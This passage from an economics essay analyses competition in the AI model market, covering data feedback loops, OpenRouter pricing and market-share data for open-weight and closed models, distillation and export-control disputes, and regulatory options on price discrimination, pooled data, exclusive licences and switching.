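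How large an advantage an entrant needs depends heavily on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose δ is 0.9 and f(N) is N/(1 + N), the share of uncertainty that N signals removed in the earlier example. An incumbent that has served ten periods then has a learning lead worth 0.91 to consumers over a new entrant. The entrant needs a basic advantage of only 0.20 to win, because it would soon learn most of what the incumbent knows. Even if the incumbent had a hundred periods of data, the entrant would need only 0.25. If learning instead continued in a straight line, an entrant facing the same lead of 0.91 would need a basic advantage equal to that whole lead.

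This calculation assumes the entrant can subsidize its first customers. Hagiu and Wright show that if prices had to be zero, consumers would compare only today's products, and the entrant in the example would again need an advantage of 0.91. Free chatbots are close to that case, although a new provider could still attract people with a larger free allowance. A learning curve can also be flat at the start if a firm needs a minimum amount of data before it learns anything useful. An entrant must then lose money for longer before it starts to catch up.

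The loop can also run separately for each customer. An assistant that remembers a user's projects and preferences becomes more useful to that user the longer they stay, which makes switching harder. Hagiu and Wright find that the same firm wins as when firms learn from all customers together, but the winner earns less, because customers foresee the disadvantage of being tied to it and must be compensated. When both kinds of learning occur, people have a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose. This is a genuine network effect, and customers' expectations can then keep a weaker product in the lead.

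Without such an effect, the firm that creates more total value wins in the main model of Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning*. Consumers may still gain little, since the winner can charge for everything it learns beyond what its rival offers. In a later article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright conclude that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

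Writers on AI policy disagree about how much data contributes to market power. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* calls fears that control of data will lead to monopoly in generative AI "unjustified and overstated". In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that market power increasingly comes from shaping who can generate and obtain data in future, and less from owning large datasets. She uses Google's search monopoly as her case study.

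Diminishing returns weaken the argument from large datasets more than they weaken Radsch's. If users' needs changed completely every month, old data would be useless and each provider would have to learn again from its current users. In the signal example, a provider with 100 users would reduce its uncertainty to 0.01 each month, and one with ten users would reduce it to 0.09. The smaller provider would never catch up, but the gap would be modest.

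### Who may learn from the chats

A provider can learn from its customers' data only if it receives the data and its terms allow training on them. If it may train on consumers' chats but promises not to train on businesses' data, business customers bring in revenue without giving it data to learn from, so revenue would be a poor measure of its data advantage. Judging by revenue figures from 2024 and 2025, such a promise would affect Anthropic more than OpenAI.

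A right to opt out may slow the loop less than it seems to. If half of 1,000 users refused to let a provider train on their chats, the uncertainty in the signal example would rise only from 0.001 to 0.002. The provider would still learn almost everything about the trait that all 1,000 users share, including what it implies about the people who refused. Opting out would protect details that appear only in one user's chats.

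When another company hosts an open-weight model, or a customer runs it on their own computers, the model's creator doesn't receive the chats unless someone sends them back. A widely used model can therefore bring its creator little data. Multi-homing weakens the loop for closed models too, because a customer who gives similar tasks to several providers lets each of them learn from much the same data, if the providers' terms allow it.

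## What market data show, and which policies follow

Demirer and colleagues collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website and archived copies of it, and matched the models to an index that combines eight capability tests. Their Microsoft records show how much each Azure business customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025.

### The market in 2025

The number of model creators on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and the number of inference providers from 27 to 90. Most of the new firms made or hosted open-weight models. The number of companies creating closed models stayed at ten from April onwards.

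Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, holding constant their test scores, age, creator and the length of text they accept. Open-weight models cost 87% less (rounded to 90% in the study's abstract) than closed models of equal measured capability. Most tokens still went to closed models. The tests may miss real differences in quality, or customers may worry about the privacy, reputation and support of open-weight models, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

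The study's introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30%, while the NBER slides by Bergemann and colleagues show nearly 50% in August 2025. The body of the study largely resolves the difference, reporting a share of about 25% in January, 45% in August and 25% again in December. The slides use an earlier version of the same data that ends at the peak.

The provider with the largest share of tokens changed several times in 2025. Anthropic had about half of all tokens early in the year, Google passed 40% around the middle, and xAI took the lead after it released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, in late August. The ten most-used models in December had about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed in February.

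Individual uses were more concentrated than the platform as a whole. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, as if two or three equal firms shared each, and translation came close to 8,000.

In Azure's records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still put over 90% of their use on a single model. The study interprets this as experimentation. However, the records count models, not providers, and nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A firm counted as using two models could therefore be using only OpenAI, and any use of Claude through Amazon would not appear in the records.

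Both datasets cover only API use. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many at young companies, and they chose a service that makes switching easy. Its figures therefore probably overstate how quickly a bank or a hospital would change models.

### Shares and prices in 2026

Open-weight models have since taken most of OpenRouter's traffic. The investor Tunguz put their share at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify in June 2026. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the platform processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, up from about 7 trillion a year earlier. One DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion of them. That model still ranked first in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* in early December, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fourth.

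EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google's models overtook Anthropic's in daily spending for the first time that year on November 30. Between early January and mid-November, paid token use rose 44-fold, but spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price per token fell 83%.

Much of that fall probably came from customers moving to cheaper models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 and found that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, almost entirely because new models offered more capability for the price. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. In the median week, the ten top-earning models accounted for 88% of paid revenue.

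The price gap between open and closed models has also become less regular. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared prices in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The last column shows the cost of running the same tests on each model, which accounts for some models using more tokens than others.

| Model | Type | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of running the tests |
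|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5 / $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2 / $6 | $640 |

Kimi K3 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tests and cost 35% less to run, compared with a 90% gap in 2025. The closed Grok 4.5 was cheaper than either open-weight model. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI, Meta puts pricing squeeze on Anthropic, OpenAI* reported that Meta undercut Grok 4.5 with Muse Spark 1.1, priced at $1.25 and $4.25.

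### How well the theory fits

The leader-and-fringe model predicts that customers who value AI most buy from the leader, that the others buy open-weight models, and that nobody uses both. The data broadly fit this prediction. OpenRouter's study, *State of AI* (2026), finds that customers use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of lower-value work. Azure's customers mostly stay with one model.

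Neither fact is strong evidence for the theory. The *State of AI* result concerns tasks, while the theory sorts customers by the total value of all their tasks. Firms might also stay with one model because testing another takes time. Some prices also don't follow the expected pattern. In late 2025, OpenRouter's users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimization but only $0.16 for legal work, where mistakes can be expensive.

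The assumption that the fringe sells at cost is also doubtful. Demirer and colleagues found large differences in what hosts charge for the same open-weight model. They estimate that a host raising its price by 1% loses only about 1.1% of its tokens. If that were the full response, a profit-maximizing host would charge about ten times its cost. But the estimate comes from day-to-day price changes, and customers may take longer to react.

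Closed-model prices seem too high to fit Smolin's view that linear API prices maximize total value, which would require prices close to cost. If open-weight models sell near cost, a closed model at ten times the price would have to cost about ten times as much to run for its price to be near cost too. Zhang and colleagues report a median gross margin of 73%, which implies a price 3.7 times the cost of serving a token.

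One of their estimates gives Smolin some support. Among models of similar capability, one priced 1% higher has a usage share only about 0.7% lower. If customers respond that weakly, a seller could earn more by raising its price, so it might be keeping the price low in order to grow. But higher-priced models may be better in ways the tests don't measure, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Other methods in the paper estimate that a 1% higher price lowers usage by up to about 2%.

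The pricing theory takes each seller's technology as fixed, so it also leaves out the main way these companies compete. It predicts that cheaper rivals will make the leader change its menu, but in the data, companies mostly respond by releasing new models. A leading model loses half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, and newer models from other companies gain about four fifths of the lost share.

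Such turnover doesn't rule out a strong data feedback loop, because a company can use what it learned from one model's users to train the next. Changes in which company leads are better evidence against one. Zhang and colleagues find that when a release puts a developer ahead, rivals close 40% to 50% of its lead within a year. A very strong loop would make that lead grow. A weaker one could still exist, since the extra revenue from such a release did not measurably decline within a year.

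High training costs can explain why so few companies compete to offer leading models, even if those companies have no advantage in data. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at $100 million to $1 billion. To recover this cost from that model alone, a company would need the model to reach annualized revenue of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch.

### Keeping open-weight rivals available

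The NBER slides list regulation, antitrust and investment incentives as future work, so the policies discussed here are inferences from the authors' models, not their proposals.

Open-weight models can benefit customers who never use them. In the earlier example of a leader and a fringe, suppose the fringe has a cost of 0.16 and then disappears. The slides' equations give the following results.

| Customer's θ | Surplus with the fringe | Surplus without it |
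|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| 0.90 | 2.07 | 1.38 |

The first customer gets no service once the fringe is gone. The last one buys only from the leader with or without the fringe, but loses a third of the surplus when the fringe is gone because the leader no longer has to offer such good terms.

Much of the fringe is now Chinese, so disputes between governments affect it directly. One is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that three US security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other firms of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), distillation isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid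 using it to build competing models. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

Restricting distillation would protect the return on training a leading model but might weaken the rivals that hold prices down. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developers already invest too little, because their customers receive much of the benefit of better models. They calculate that a small improvement in capability is worth 17% more to society than to the company that makes it. The calculation assumes rivals' behaviour stays fixed, but it suggests that unlimited copying would do some harm. If distillation contributes little to Chinese progress, a ban would have little effect, good or bad.

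Export controls could reduce the supply of open-weight models from the US or China. US controls restrict the chips that Chinese developers can buy. China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, though AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The exemption would keep existing models available, but models lose customers so quickly that open-weight models would soon stop restraining prices if their developers released no new ones.

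A government could also encourage open-weight releases. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Taboga warns that companies without a large customer base or other products are the most exposed to new competition. When Kimi K3 came out, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2% and 5%. Other news moved markets on the same days, so these figures are only suggestive. If the pattern is real, supporting one open-weight developer could drive others out of the market.

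### Limits on price discrimination

A rule that forces a provider to sell a single plan can leave light users without service. In the two-plan example from the first section, which has one light and one heavy user, a seller limited to one plan could earn 40 by charging each user 20, or 60 by selling the large plan to the heavy user alone. It would choose the second option, so the light user would lose access and the heavy user would lose a surplus of 15.

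With five light users, the same rule would help the heavy user. The seller would earn 120 by offering everyone the large plan at 20, so the heavy user's surplus would rise from 15 to 40. A regulator would therefore need to know the mix of customers, which companies don't publish.

Banning artificial limits on cheap plans carries a similar risk. Suppose there are two heavy users for each light one. With the daily limit from the first section, the seller earns 124 from offering both plans and 120 from the large plan alone, so it offers both. Without the limit, offering both earns only 110, so the seller drops the small plan and each heavy user's surplus falls from 7 to zero.

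Providers can also discriminate without changing their prices. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points to differences in speed, reliability and place in the queue, which are hard for outsiders to observe and which providers can justify by citing capacity or safety. This matters most when a provider also competes with its customers, as Anthropic does when it sells both a coding assistant and the models behind rival assistants. A duty to treat such customers equally would address that conflict while still allowing ordinary service tiers. But regulators would need access to records of how requests were served, and equal treatment could prevent a provider from prioritizing urgent work.

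*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyzes a provider that sells model use and fine-tuning to competing firms. In its model, stronger price competition among the firms leads them to fine-tune on less data, and can reduce the provider's profit if the firms already compete hard on quality.

Existing law covers only part of this. The main US statute on price discrimination, the Robinson-Patman Act, applies to goods and not to services such as model access. EU law forbids a dominant company from disadvantaging some trading partners by offering them worse terms for equivalent transactions, but a regulator must first establish dominance. That would be hard to establish from OpenRouter's records because the lead changes so often. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta's terms unfairly kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, but that case concerns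 access to users rather than model prices.

### Rules on pooled data

Asking each user for consent doesn't solve the problem of data externalities, because other people's data reveal much of the same information about them. For chatbots, this suggests regulating what a provider may do with pooled data, as well as asking who agreed to share them. A rule could let a provider use chats to improve its answers but not to estimate what customers would pay. Such a rule would target the harm in Bonatti's model, but it would be hard to enforce because the same data can serve both purposes.

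The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, relies mainly on individual rights and on requiring companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or legitimate interest. It also limits companies to using the data for stated purposes, which is part of the remedy, but it doesn't put a price on what one person's data reveal about others.

A stronger measure would require a leading provider to share data with its rivals. Because data have diminishing returns, this would help rivals little with common requests and more with rare tasks. Chats about rare tasks are also the most likely to identify someone, so the data most useful for competition would also pose the greatest risk to privacy.

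A US court has already ordered data sharing in a neighbouring market. In September 2025, it told Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its search engine, after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. There is no comparable finding about a language-model provider, so a similar order is not yet justified.

### Exclusive data licences

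A ban on exclusive licences would let more AI companies train on the same archive. In the earlier example with moderate rivalry (r = 0.5), a ban would cost the data owner 0.25 and give company B the information.

It would also lower the two companies' combined payoff, before they pay for the data, from 2.25 to 2, because B would gain less than A would lose. The example leaves out the companies' own customers, who might gain from a choice of two good products. A ban makes more sense if that gain is large and the archive has no close substitute. Otherwise, it may mainly reduce what publishers earn and can spend on new material.

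Competition authorities in the EU and the US generally judge exclusive deals by their effects. The US court's order against Google prohibits exclusive distribution contracts, including for the Gemini app, but doesn't cover licences for training data. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI on unfair terms. That investigation concerns almost the opposite problem, a buyer that may be too powerful to need an exclusive licence.

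British and American authorities have paid more attention to partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that such partnerships could tie developers to one cloud and give the cloud company sensitive information about its rivals. In March, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation.

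### Easier switching

A provider faces pressure when its customers can easily leave, even if most of them stay. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud services to remove obstacles to switching, and from January 12, 2027, it forbids them to charge customers for leaving. An equivalent rule for AI assistants might let users take their chat history and saved preferences to another provider. That would weaken the feedback loop in which a product improves by learning about an individual customer.

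Removing fees and technical obstacles would leave other barriers to switching models. Developers on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of code, yet Zhang and colleagues find that half of the adjustment to a new model takes five and a half weeks. Customers first have to test the model on their own work, so public test suites for common tasks such as processing invoices might help more than another right to export data.

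Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, show how companies' responses could undo some of the benefit. In their analysis, a business gets better at adapting one developer's AI model as people use it, which discourages the business from switching to a later rival. Making the rival's model easier to adapt helps in the second period but can cause a larger loss in the first. They also find that a small subsidy for using models can benefit both developers, the business and its customers. A government would have to keep the subsidy small and predict how developers would change their prices and openness in response.
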